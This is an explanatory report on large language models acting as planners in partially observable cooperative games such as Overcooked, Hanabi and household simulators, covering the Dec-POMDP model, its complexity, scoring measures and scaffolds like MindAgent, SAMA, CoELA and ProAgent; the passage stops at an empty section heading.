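# Large language models as planners in partially observable cooperative games

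## The games, the players and how a language model acts in them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learnt from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. It can play a game if additional code describes the game in words and turns the model's replies into moves. This report covers how LLMs play partially observable cooperative games, in which all players share one score and no player sees everything that matters. Researchers use these games as small, measurable models of teamwork, for instance between a person and a household robot. A player has to break the shared goal into subtasks (decomposition), decide who does each one (assignment), keep track of what happens out of its sight, and anticipate what its partner will do next.

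The cooperative games in this report are common-payoff games, in which every player gets the same reward when the team scores. Game theorists also use "cooperative game" for games about binding agreements between coalitions. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to show that overestimating a partner can hurt an agent's score even when overestimating an opponent does not. In the competitive game, an agent that expects perfect play from its opponent settles for a safe 3 points, and gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the common-payoff game, an agent that expects perfect play from its partner tries for a joint prize of 8, but the team gets only 1 if the partner blunders.

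### What can be hidden from a player

Three different things can be hidden, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The state of the world is where the objects are, what is in the pot, which cards a player holds. A player can often fill this gap by going to look, or a partner can report it. Partial observability, in the strict sense, means only that each player sees part of this state. (The standard formal model of a team in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.)

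Task knowledge is a recipe or a building plan that only one player has. The others cannot learn it by exploring the kitchen, so that player must share it.

The partner's intention is what the partner means to do next and how it will interpret a signal. This can be hidden even when every object is visible. A player can ask, if the game allows talk; otherwise it has to infer the intention from behaviour or rely on a convention, a shared rule for which another would have worked equally well. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by including the partner in the state. The agent must then estimate the partner's beliefs and way of playing, which it never observes directly, as well as the state of the kitchen. The problem goes away only under centralised planning, where one planner controls all the players. Under decentralised planning, each player runs its own planner,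 so the players must guess each other's intentions or communicate them.

### The test games

Overcooked is a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified research version, Overcooked-AI, which much later work uses or alters. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and take it to the serving area. Each soup earns 20 points, and the experiments count the points earned in 400 time steps. A cook has six basic moves: four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front. The five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks easily collide. In Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round.

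In Overcooked-AI, both cooks see the whole kitchen and know the recipe, so *REVECA* (2024), a paper on cooperative language agents, classes the game as fully observable, unlike the household simulators described below. The partner's plan is still hidden, and several variants give the partner more possible plans. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes, so a cook has to notice whether its partner is making onion or tomato soup. An agent that has only learnt to make onion soup spoils the partner's pot. In the version that Biswas and colleagues use, the pair can make any of three salads, each of which needs one ingredient from either side of the kitchen, and the players must settle on the same salad without talking.

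Other variants change the format. *VS-Bench* (2025) presents the kitchen as an image, shortens cooking to 5 time steps and ends the game after 50. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) adds timed orders and lets a person and an AI player talk by text or speech during play. Because "Overcooked" refers to a family of games, a raw score in one is a poor guide to performance in another.

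In *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two agents, Alice and Bob, work in separate halves of a kitchen and can exchange things only over a shared counter. Alice has the ingredients, the dishes, a chopping board and a blender; Bob has the oven, the pot and the delivery point. Both receive the full state at every time step, but only one has the recipe, so the hard part is telling the other player what to do and when. For baked pumpkin soup, Alice has to fetch a pumpkin, cut it and put the slices on the counter. Bob bakes the slices for three time steps, cooks them in the pot for three more, and then needs a dish from Alice before he can deliver the soup. The benchmark has 30 such tasks at six levels of difficulty, from 2 collaborative actions at the lowest level to 17 at the highest.

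Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards so that each player sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The team must build one pile per colour in ascending order, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight information tokens to give a hint, which points out all cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Discarding a card returns one token to the team. If a player plays a card that fits no pile, the team loses one of its three lives. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) let a team that loses its last life keep the points it has scored. Under stricter scoring it gets zero, which matters when comparing results.

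Hanabi's rules are common knowledge, but the state is partly hidden (players cannot see their own cards or the order of the deck), and so is the intention behind each hint. Hints convey so little information that good teams give them extra meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention agents trained together that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable. The convention is a good one, but a newcomer to the team would not know it.

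The household games take place in simulated homes of several rooms, where two players find objects and put them where they belong. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses two of them to test CoELA, its language-model agent. In the transport task (TDW-MAT), the players carry as many of ten target objects as they can to a goal position within 3,000 frames. A player can hold two things at once, and a container holds three more objects, so fetching a basket first may be worth the detour. In the housework task (C-WAH), the players have 250 steps to meet three to five subgoals, such as putting two plates on the dinner table. In the simpler mode of this task, a player receives full information about the room it is in and nothing about the other rooms. Both players know the goal, but neither knows what lies outside its view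 or what its partner intends to do. They can find out through messages, but these take time, and in the housework task sending one uses up a step.

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) has 100,000 tasks in everyday language for a robot and a simulated human. Some let the players work in any order, some require a certain sequence of steps or a certain arrangement of objects, and some include work the robot cannot do, such as washing dishes. In the partially observed setting, the players know the layout of the house but not where the objects are, though the robot also draws on what the human sees. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) uses a version without this advantage, in which each player learns about objects only from its own field of view unless the experimenters open a channel between them.

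Minecraft is a game set in a world of cubic blocks, where players dig up materials, turn them into tools by fixed recipes and build structures. Researchers use it for cooperative tasks, such as cooking a meal or constructing a building from a plan. The world extends far beyond what any player can see, so part of the state is usually hidden. Designers can also hide task knowledge by giving each player only part of the recipe or plan.

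Grid worlds simplify the problem further. In the *MASBench* game (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), four to eight agents gather wood, sand and stone on a map of 15 by 15 or 18 by 18 cells and take them to warehouses. Each agent sees only a small window around itself and can carry only one type of resource at a time. A warehouse may have room for stone but none for sand, so agents need to know what it has room for as well as where it is. The game lasts 50 rounds. In each round, an agent makes one basic move and may send one message to one teammate, who receives it a round later. Agents don't know what a teammate intends to do unless the teammate has announced it.

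### One turn of a language-model player

The model by itself only produces text. The code around it, called the scaffold, builds the prompts, stores the history and carries out the commands. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness and defines an LLM agent as the model plus the harness. Scaffolds differ a good deal, but their basic loop is much the same.

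The model first receives an observation in words. For Overcooked, *LLM-Coordination* (2023) gives the model the rules, a short description of the kitchen and the number of onion dispensers and cookers. In the housework task of Zhang and colleagues, a typical prompt contains the goal (put a wine, a pancake, a poundcake, a juice and an apple on the kitchen table), what Alice holds and has found, which rooms nobody has explored, where she last saw Bob, the dialogue so far and her latest actions. It ends with a lettered list of everything she could do now: check a particular cabinet, explore the bedroom, pick up the apple, or send Bob a message the model has already drafted.

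The model then writes out its reasoning and picks an action. In the example, the reasoning covers what Bob is doing, and the model chooses to check the next kitchen cabinet. This is a high-level action, a command that a fixed routine turns into many small game moves. Ordinary path-finding code works out the route, and the simulator receives instructions such as "move forward 0.5 m". When the command succeeds or fails, the scaffold adds the result to the prompt and the loop repeats.

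Szlatincsán and colleagues express this as a formula. Let *H* be the prompt history, *o* the new observation, *R* the reasoning and *a* the chosen action. The model produces *R* and *a* from *H* + *o*, and the next history is *H* + *o* + *R* + *a*, where the plus sign means appending text. The players' only record of the past is this text, so a fact that never entered the prompt, or has dropped out of it, cannot affect the next decision.

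The scaffold may also handle invalid commands. In Collab-Overcooked, a rule-based checker checks each action, for example by testing whether the object is there. If the action is invalid, the model receives an error message and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

In the household simulators, a single command can take hundreds of frames, and the partner keeps acting in the meantime. In one prompt that Zhang and colleagues print, 295 frames separate two successive commands in Alice's log. The two players therefore rarely replan at the same moment, as Szlatincsán and colleagues note, and each usually decides while the other is still carrying out a command. Bob may pick up a cup in a room Alice cannot see after she has recorded its location, and she may then set off to fetch it from there. The grid world of Chu and colleagues avoids this difficulty because all agents choose their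 moves in the same round, though their messages still arrive one round late.

### Why most studies use high-level actions

Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs made good high-level plans but were poor at low-level control, so they used code for that. This also saves the time and money of calling the model at every half-metre step.

The choice removes a fair amount from the test, though, because the routine takes over route-finding and the handling of objects, which account for much of the difficulty of a kitchen like Cramped Room for players who choose every step themselves. A list of available actions also spares the model from working out what is possible at the moment, as a person in the same position would have to. PARTNR goes further and constrains the model's output so that it can name only valid actions on objects it has observed.

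Many household experiments also use "oracle" skills, routines that read the simulator's internal data. When Chang and colleagues replaced these with learned skills, which fail more often, the success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.57. Results with oracle skills are best read as measuring how well a model chooses and orders subtasks when its actions are carried out reliably. That is reasonable to isolate in a study of planning, but it doesn't show that the model can complete the whole task without oracle skills.

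### Teams and measures

In self-play, a team consists of copies of one agent. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, fill all seats at the Hanabi table with independent instances of the same model. Cross-play teams up agents that different people developed or that learnt separately. Researchers call it zero-shot coordination when partners must play well at once, without prior agreement or practice together. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward by trial and error, "self-play" usually also means that the agent learnt to play well by playing with itself, whereas an LLM in self-play may have had no training in the game. Self-play can make either kind of agent look better than it is, since copies tend to interpret a situation in the same way.

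Kitchen games and Hanabi have built-in scoring. For the household tasks in PARTNR, Chang and colleagues use four main measures, which later work on the benchmark has kept. Success rate is the share of tasks in which the team met every condition. Percent complete is the share of conditions the team met, so a team that meets four out of five fails the task but scores 80%. Simulation steps measure how long the work took in simulated time, which excludes the model's computing time. Planning cycles count how often each planner calls its model during a task, which gives a rough guide to that computing time.

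Sun and colleagues' "progress completeness" differs from percent complete in PARTNR despite the similar name. It compares each player's actions with reference sequences written by hand for every task. The score is (1 + β²)*D* / (*m* + β²*n*), where *D* is the length of the longest sequence of reference actions that the player carried out in the right order (other actions may come in between), *m* is the length of the reference and *n* is the number of actions the player took. The parameter β sets how heavily superfluous actions count. Each player is scored against the best-matching reference, and the scores are averaged over the players. With β at 1, a player who completes a nine-action reference but adds three useless actions gets 18/21, or about 0.86. Those three actions would not affect percent complete in PARTNR, provided they undid nothing. Chang and colleagues measure such waste separately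 as extraneous effort, the share of successful actions that did not raise percent complete.

Chu and colleagues divide the resources delivered by the total that a simple planner with the full map would deliver. A score of 100 means matching that planner, which has not been proven optimal.

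## Why dividing work is hard when no player sees everything

Chu and colleagues measure performance against a planner that has the full map and commands every agent. Players in a decentralised team have neither advantage. Two cooks in a hypothetical kitchen would find it harder to divide the work without someone directing them, even if both could see every object and knew the recipe.

### One soup, two cooks

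The soup needs a chopped onion and a chopped tomato. A cook takes 4 time steps to fetch and chop each one. The pot then boils unattended for 10 steps, which is ample time to fetch a plate, and serving takes 2 steps. A cook working alone needs 4 + 4 + 10 + 2 = 20 steps. Two cooks who take one vegetable each need 4 + 10 + 2 = 16.

A third cook would not help, because chopping, boiling and serving have to happen in that order. The longest chain of subtasks in which each can start only after the previous one finishes (the critical path) sets a minimum time for the whole job, here 16 steps.

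The cooks can know all this and still divide the work badly. If both chop an onion first, the tomato isn't ready until step 8 and the soup isn't ready until step 20, so the second cook saves the team no time.

| | Bob starts with the onion | Bob starts with the tomato |
|---|---|---|
| Alice starts with the onion | 20 steps | 16 steps |
| Alice starts with the tomato | 16 steps | 20 steps |

The two best plans differ only in which cook starts with the onion, and nothing in the kitchen favours either plan. Suppose each cook independently starts with the onion with probability *p*. They choose the same vegetable and clash with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so the expected time is 16 + 4[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] steps. The minimum is 18 steps, at *p* = ½. Two cooks who reason identically and never randomise always choose the same vegetable, so they always need 20 steps. Two copies of one language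 model are in roughly this position, though random word choice or a difference between their prompts may lead them to choose differently.

To reach 16, the cooks have to break the symmetry by finding some difference between them that determines which half of the plan each takes. A rule such as "Player 1 takes the first ingredient on the list" is enough. Such a convention adds no work during play, but it works only if both cooks share it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of tie-breaking in a narrow tunnel. In the paper's game Cat and Dog, two models gave the same light opposite meanings.

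A message can replace the convention. If the cooks spend one step agreeing that Alice takes the onion, the soup is ready after 17 steps. A message that takes *c* steps gives a total of 16 + *c*, against 18 for guessing, so it is worth sending if it takes less than 2 steps. The cooks can also coordinate by watching each other. If they notice a clash after one wasted step and both choose again at random until they choose different tasks, they will clash once on average, which again gives an average of 17 steps. With a wall between them, they would discover the clash only when two chopped onions arrived at the pot.

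### The formal model

The Dec-POMDP adds hidden information and chance to this picture. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for two players by these parts:

- a finite set of states *S*, one of which is the start;
- a set of actions for each player, *A*₁ and *A*₂;
- the probability *P* of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
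- a single reward *R* for the team, which depends on the state and both actions;
- a set of possible observations for each player, Ω₁ and Ω₂, with the probability *O* that the players receive a particular pair of them;
- a horizon *T*, the number of steps in the game.

A local policy specifies the action one player takes after each sequence of observations that player might have had. A joint policy consists of one local policy per player, and solving the game means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

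The rulebook has to work from the player's own history because Bob cannot act on what only Alice has seen, and his latest observation may be ambiguous. An empty chopping board looks the same whether Alice has not started or has already put the tomato in the pot. If Bob remembers seeing her carry a tomato two steps ago, he can tell which is more likely. For language-model players, whose history is the text in their prompts, Hayler and colleagues restate the model with a written description of every history. These descriptions include the player's own past actions.

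A Dec-POMDP planner can work out both players' policies before the game. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) assumes that the agents share information fully at that stage. If a soup needs an onion and a tomato, the planner can assign one ingredient to each player. Language-model players usually skip this stage and improvise separately. They can therefore fail even when a good joint policy is easy to find, because each player may follow its part of a different joint policy.

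### How hard it is to find the best joint policy

Bernstein and colleagues proved that, in the finite-horizon problem, deciding whether any joint policy's expected reward reaches a given threshold is NEXP-complete even for two players, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could always guess the right path, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of these. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most theorists believe that, without such guesses, even exponential time is not enough in the worst case.

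Dividing work is hard when no player sees everything, partly because each player has so many possible local policies, which assign a move to every history of observations. A player with six moves, as in Overcooked-AI, and only two possible observations per step has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories over 3 steps, and therefore 6⁷, or about 280,000, possible policies. Over 10 steps, each player has 1,023 histories and about 10⁷⁹⁶ policies.

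The number of possible policies explains only part of the difficulty, because a lone player with a partial view has just as many to choose from. The lone player's problem, the ordinary POMDP, is PSPACE-complete, and known exact methods need only exponential time. That player can summarize its history as a belief state, which gives a probability for each state of the world, and look for the best action given that belief. In a team, Alice's best action also depends on what Bob will do after each of the histories he may have had, and his best action depends on her policy in the same way. Their policies have to work together across situations that neither player can tell apart.

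In the first version of their paper, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) built their proof on this need to fit together. The environment picks two squares on a huge grid and shows one to each player. Each player then names a tile for the square they see, and the team loses a point if the players give the same square different tiles or give neighbouring squares tiles that don't match. Since neither player knows the other's square, they can be sure of losing no points only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Deciding whether such a tiling exists was already known to be NEXP-complete.

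The 2002 version strengthens the result in a way that matters for household games, showing that the problem is just as hard for two players even when their combined observations would reveal the whole state. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that if the players could share those observations at every step without penalty, the problem would become P-complete, and so solvable in polynomial time. The extra difficulty therefore comes from each player having only part of the information. In the classes that Goldman and Zilberstein analyse, letting players send messages at a penalty leaves the worst case just as hard.

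All of this concerns the worst case, so a particular kitchen may still be easy. Goldman and Zilberstein describe one easy class, in which two robots head for a single fixed meeting point and neither affects the other's movements or observations. Each can plan its own route, and the two routes together are optimal. This is fairly close to the situation of two players who collect objects from separate rooms, but not to that of two cooks who share one pot and block each other's way.

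The theorem does not rule out good play that falls short of the optimum either. Guaranteeing near-optimal play is harder. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems: The Price of Silence* (2003) describes complexity bounds that remain even when approximation is allowed. For games without a fixed end, no algorithm can find the exact optimum in every case. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) presents a method that gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time, though that time can be very long. A language model offers no such guarantee. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a language model will play Overcooked badly, and it does not explain bad play if that happens.

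### The partner's plan as part of the hidden state

If Alice and Bob worked out their policies together, Alice knows what Bob will do after any given history but not which history he has had, so her belief state has to cover his history as well as the state of the kitchen. If they never planned together, she also has to estimate his policy, as in the model of Biswas and colleagues. The problem can also become recursive, because Bob's choice may depend on what he expects Alice to do.

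The soup example shows how much time this knowledge can save. Suppose a wall separates the cooks, and let *b* be the probability Alice assigns to Bob starting with the onion. The expected time is 20 − 4*b* steps if she takes the tomato and 16 + 4*b* if she takes the onion, so she should take the tomato when *b* is above ½. Knowing Bob's choice for certain would save, on average, the smaller of 4*b* and 4(1 − *b*) steps. This is 2 steps when she thinks both choices are equally likely, but only 0.4 when she is 90% sure. A message that takes one step is therefore worth sending only when *b* is between ¼ and ¾. Outside that range, Alice does better to rely on her partner model and start chopping.

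Goldman and Zilberstein build this trade-off into the formal model by adding a set of possible messages and a penalty for sending each one, with no penalty for silence. Each player then needs one policy for choosing messages and another for choosing actions. They assume that messages arrive instantly and that an exchange reveals the whole state. These assumptions are optimistic for language-model players, whose messages can arrive late or leave out an important fact.

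*Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) works out when two agents should report their positions while they try to meet. Each move carries a penalty of 1 and may fail. When the penalty for sending a message is higher, the agents wait longer before they report, so that the exchange improves their choice of meeting place more. When their moves are less reliable, they report more often. The "myopic-greedy" method approximates the best policy but isn't guaranteed to find it.

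### What a report can lose

In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026, March version) study what happens when a message doesn't settle the matter completely, as it has so far. They treat a system of language models as a finite network in which information flows one way, from agents that receive signals, through their messages, to a final decision. They prove that no such network can beat a single ideal decision maker that receives all the same signals and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, because that decision maker could always imitate the network.

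When all the agents work from the same evidence, the loss from passing on a message instead of the full evidence can be calculated exactly. If the final agent must state probabilities and is graded by a proper scoring rule, which gives honest probabilities the best average score, the loss is the average divergence between the probabilities supported by the full evidence and those supported by the message. For example, suppose a helper sees Bob chopping an onion but reports only that "Bob is chopping". The full evidence gives the onion a probability of 1, while the report leaves it at ½. Under a logarithmic score, that is a loss of one bit, and in the soup example it is a loss of 2 steps. Leaving out the colour of Bob's apron would lose nothing, because the colour doesn't affect the decision.

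The theorem's assumptions differ from the situation of two players in a house. Its network has no loops, so nobody can ask a question back. The players in the house also have private observations, and Ao and colleagues note that their reduction for common evidence fails in that case. An ideal central decision maker still sets the upper limit on performance, but a real language model may overlook things in a long prompt, so splitting the material between several models could help. A second player can also share the physical work, which a theorem about decisions leaves out.

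The paper's own experiment tested GPT-4.1 mini on 200 multiple-choice exam questions. The model answered 90.7% correctly on its own, 41.2% through a chain of two agents and 22.5% through a chain of five. The experiment's design contributes to this drop. In the three-agent chain, for example, the first agent's instructions were to analyse the question without answering it, and the later agents never saw the question. On 50 of the questions, three-agent chains scored 75.2% when they passed on a probability for each answer and 58.1% when they passed on prose. The two conditions differ in more than format, since an agent that reports probabilities has in effect answered the question.

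In the November 2026 revision, Ao and colleagues let a coordinator recheck the original records at a cost, much as a player can walk over and look. Each helper knows whether its own source has a usable resource and which one it is, but can send only a limited number of different reports. For a broad class of allocation problems, they prove that two kinds of report are enough to reach the lowest expected cost. A location report identifies the likeliest resources, and a status report indicates whether the source has any usable resource. Identical helpers may need different instructions, which is symmetry breaking again. In one case, each source is empty with probability 0.4, its likeliest resource has probability 0.1, reports are yes or no, and one resource is enough. Exactly two helpers should then report status and all the others location, however large the team.

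The choice of what helpers report can matter a lot. Suppose a coordinator needs to find one outside provider from any of 100 appointments. Each appointment has a 10% chance of having one, who is equally likely to be any of 100 people, and its helper can send only yes or no. If the helpers answer "is it this particular person?", the coordinator can finish without reading any records in about 10% of cases, but reads about nine on average, according to the formula of Ao and colleagues. If they answer "is there anyone?", the coordinator almost always has to read a record, but never more than one. The result requires independent sources with known probabilities and a designer who fixes the reporting rules in advance. Players in a household game usually have to decide for themselves what to report, and a player who has found the cup can often carry it to the table without help.

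## Systems that split a goal and assign the parts

When two cooks share the onion-and-tomato soup, Alice may start the pot before the tomato is in it, which puts dependent steps in the wrong order. Bob may try to chop a tomato he hasn't picked up, which the game rejects as illegal. He may also stand idle while Alice chops, or his share may be so small that she does nearly all the work. Since 2023, researchers have built scaffolds to prevent these failures. Some use one model to control every player, while others give each player its own planner, with or without messages between players. More recent scaffolds add code that records which subtasks depend on others, or that simulates possible futures before each move.

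Most of the evidence about individual parts of these designs comes from ablations, in which a system's own designers remove or replace one part and run the game again. An ablation can show that a part helped one model in one game, given the rest of the scaffold, but not that other models need it. A stronger model may not make the mistakes that the part corrects. Designers also usually tune their prompts with every part in place, so removing one may lower the score more than if the system had been designed without it. Nor does an ablation show why the part helped. If a planner scores worse without a written analysis, the reason may be that the analysis divided the labour, or only that writing it let the model reason at greater length. Designers also choose where to run the test, and the main ablations for three of the systems below each used a single kitchen or level.

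### One planner for the whole team

*MindAgent* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses a single GPT-4 dispatcher to direct two to four cooks in its game CuisineWorld, a text-based kitchen with 33 dishes. New orders keep arriving and expire if the cooks take too long. Every cook can reach every location at any time, so there are no routes to plan. The dispatcher sees the whole kitchen, so the problem is fully observable and has a single decision maker.

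At each step, the prompt contains the recipes, the rules, hints, a worked example of another dish, the current state and the recent history. The model replies with one command per cook: go to a place, get an item, put down the held item, switch on a tool, or do nothing. Code then checks each command and returns an error message if it isn't feasible.

For the soup order, the dispatcher would send both cooks to the storage area, then write "Alice gets the onion, Bob gets the tomato", and continue giving commands until the order is complete. Both commands come from the same reply, so the cooks won't go for the same vegetable unless the model assigns it to both of them.

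Gong and colleagues also express the assignment as an optimisation problem. Let *v* be 1 if a given agent takes a given subtask and 0 otherwise, and let *u* be the quality of that agent's work minus its cost. The planner should maximise the sum of *uv*, with at most one agent on each subtask and the total working time under a limit. The formula has no term for the order of subtasks. Its time limit applies to the cooks' combined working time, so a plan in which Alice chops both vegetables while Bob watches uses as much time as one in which they chop one each. The designers put the constraints into words and rely on GPT-4 to respect them, rather than having it solve the formula.

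The collaboration score is the share of orders that the team completes before they expire, averaged over five rates at which orders arrive. Across 12 levels, GPT-4 scored 0.673 with two cooks, 0.694 with three and 0.692 with four. The baselines were other language models. On one level with two cooks, Claude 2 scored 0.31, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 completed no orders. When orders arrived at the slowest rate, adding cooks lowered the share completed, from 94% with two cooks to 91% with three and 86% with four.

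In the ablation on that same level, removing feedback from the game lowered the score from 0.764 to 0.311, and the dispatcher repeated its mistakes and got stuck for long periods. Leaving out the hints, or cutting the worked example to two steps, lowered the score only to about 0.71. That difference is too small to interpret, because the paper's comparison of models gives 0.686 for what appears to be the same full set-up. The large drop concerns illegal and repeated commands, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 divides work once its commands are legal.

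In *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) describe SAMA, a system in which GPT-4 assigns subgoals and policies trained by reinforcement learning choose the moves. In each round, GPT-4 receives a manual of the game, the current state and each agent's situation. It names the next goal and splits it into one subgoal for each agent. A learned policy then chooses the agent's moves based on its subgoal and local observation. GPT-4 also writes the code that checks whether an agent has achieved its subgoal, and the result, 0 or 1, serves as the reward in training.

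For the soup, SAMA's goal might be "get the vegetables into the pot", with the onion for Alice and the tomato for Bob. In the next round, the pot is boiling and someone has to fetch a plate, but the design still requires two subgoals. The paper's Overcooked subgoals include one in which a chef goes to the bar and waits. For MiniRTS, a strategy game, a worked example in the prompt broadens the second subgoal so that no agent is idle.

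Li and colleagues tested SAMA in self-play in the five Overcooked-AI kitchens and compared it with agents that had learnt the whole game by reinforcement learning. In Forced Coordination, SAMA came close to the best of these agents with about a tenth of the training. Choosing goals one round at a time worked better than writing out the whole sequence at the start, because writing the whole sequence gave the model more chances to make a mistake. Replanning after a failed subgoal also helped, though in most cases only when SAMA could do so more than once. However, to replan, SAMA resets the game to the point before the failure, which an ordinary game does not allow, and the reported results leave out the failed attempts.

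SAMA and two other language-model planners all failed a test in which two agents had to reach targets on a frozen lake without falling through holes. The agents' observations contained only their own and each other's coordinates. A language model can use common sense to work out the steps of making soup, but not to locate holes that no agent has seen.

### Poor planning with a full view

A central planner can fail even when nothing is hidden. *ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a kitchen with one to three cooks and orders of one to four dishes. A single model sees the whole kitchen and writes every cook's actions. The benchmark removes most other difficulties by using code to find the shortest paths, letting cooks walk through each other, and fixing how long each action takes. For the soup order, the model would write a complete script for Alice (move to the onions,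 pick one up, move to the board, chop) and another for Bob.

GPT-5 completed 65% of the orders, including 81% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 47%, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 45%, Claude Opus 4.1 13% and Qwen3-Max-Preview 2%. People completed all of them and were faster. The same paper includes abstract versions of the tasks, in which the models only have to decide who should do what and when. The best models came within 1 to 7% of the shortest possible time on these versions.

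The planner had all the information and controlled everyone, so these failures can't come from missing information or a misjudged partner. Abstract scheduling doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either, since the models can work out that Bob should chop the tomato while Alice chops the onion. They probably lose accuracy over a long list of concrete moves, where they have to keep track of who is holding what and which board is free. In the simpler of the two prompting methods, the model writes the whole plan from the initial state, so it never gets an error message that would let it fix a mistake. This fits the sharp drop that Gong and colleagues found without feedback. The scores are from 2025 models, and newer ones may do considerably better.

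A low score in a partially observable game doesn't by itself show that hidden information caused the failure, because the same team might also have failed if it could see the full game state.

A central planner can assign every player's task in one reply, and Gong and colleagues point out that a single dispatcher needs fewer model calls than a planner for each player. But the number of joint moves grows exponentially with the number of players. Two cooks with six moves each have 36 joint moves, and four cooks have 1,296. A central planner also needs everyone's observations and players who follow its instructions. If Alice and Bob are in different rooms, someone has to send the planner their observations, and a partner built by someone else may not follow its instructions. Decentralised planning avoids both requirements, but the players' plans may clash. None of the papers covered in this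 section compares the two designs with the same game, model and information, though Chang and colleagues do so in PARTNR.

### One planner per player, with messages

CoELA, the household agent of Zhang and colleagues, has five modules. Perception recognises objects in the camera image, and memory stores the map, task progress and what the partner was last doing. A communication module drafts a message, a planning module chooses the next high-level action, and an execution module carries it out. The message is drafted before the planner chooses an action, so the planner can compare sending that specific message with doing a step of work.

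In the soup kitchen, Alice's communication module might draft "I'll take the onion, can you do the tomato?" Her planner then chooses whether to fetch the onion, fetch the tomato or send the message. If she sends it, the text appears in Bob's next prompt, and Bob can agree, propose something else or ignore it. No code stores a joint plan or enforces promises. Each player chooses again when its current action ends. A player revises the plan by making a different choice, and the partner learns of the change by watching or from another message.

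In the housework task, two CoELA agents running on GPT-4 needed 57 steps on average. A pair of conventional planners based on tree search needed 75, and a single planner of this type needed 111. A pair with one agent of each kind needed 59. The test had only ten tasks, and because of cost, CoELA was run once on each, while the conventional planners were run five times. In the transport task, the CoELA pair, also running on GPT-4, delivered 71% of the objects, compared with 61% for a pair of rule-based planners.

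Turning off the messages between two CoELA agents made no significant difference. Removing the memory nearly doubled the number of steps, and without the execution module the agents struggled to finish any task. Messages may have made little difference because each one uses up a step, so the time saved by better coordination may have roughly matched the time used for talking. The task also requires little decomposition. The goal is a list of objects and destinations, mostly in no fixed order, and two players can share it fairly well by each doing whatever the other doesn't seem to be doing. A recipe with dependent steps would test the same design harder.

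Some messages were useless. In one run, Alice saw Bob with a container in one hand and a target object in the other, and told him to put the object in the container, which he was already doing. Her planner works only with whole high-level actions, so it could not recognise one that was half finished. In another run, the model miscounted the objects the team still had to find.

### One planner per player, without messages

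*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has the agent observe its teammate instead of talking to it. The agent plays Overcooked-AI, where only the teammate's plan is hidden. At each decision, code turns the state into text, and the language model writes an analysis of the scene, then a guess at what its teammate intends, then a skill for itself, such as picking up an onion. A verifier checks whether the skill is possible. If it isn't, the model goes through the preconditions one by one, identifies the one that failed and chooses again. A path-finding routine carries out the skill, and a correction step later compares the guess with what the teammate did.

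ProAgent's output for Alice might read: "Bob is walking towards the onions with empty hands. I guess he will pick one up. Plan: pick up a tomato." If she chose to put the tomato in the pot before chopping it, the verifier would reject the plan and she would have to choose again. At the start, Bob hasn't moved, so Alice has no basis for a guess, and two copies of ProAgent may still choose conflicting plans. If a wall hid Bob from Alice, ProAgent would lose its main source of evidence about what he intends to do.

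ProAgent played with five types of agent that had learnt Overcooked by reinforcement learning, some by playing with copies of themselves and others with varied populations of partners. These agents also served as baselines. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, ProAgent averaged about 127 points across its partners, and the best trained agent about 98. As Player 0, ProAgent had the highest average in all five kitchens. As Player 1, it narrowly missed the highest average in Cramped Room and did badly in Forced Coordination, with 31 points against 62 for the best trained agent. It also came first in four of the five kitchens when its partners were models that imitate recorded human games, used as stand-ins for human players.

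In the Cramped Room ablation, the full system scored 204 points. Removing the guess about the teammate lowered the score to 184, and removing the analysis as well lowered it to 100. At 20 points a soup, the guess added one soup per game and the analysis about four. Without the verifier, the success rate over 100 steps fell to 20%.

The written reasoning and the legality check thus mattered more here than the inference about the partner, the part that handles assignment. The choice of kitchen may partly explain this, since a good guess about the partner could well matter more in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can deliver a soup alone, than in Cramped Room.

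### Recording which step depends on which

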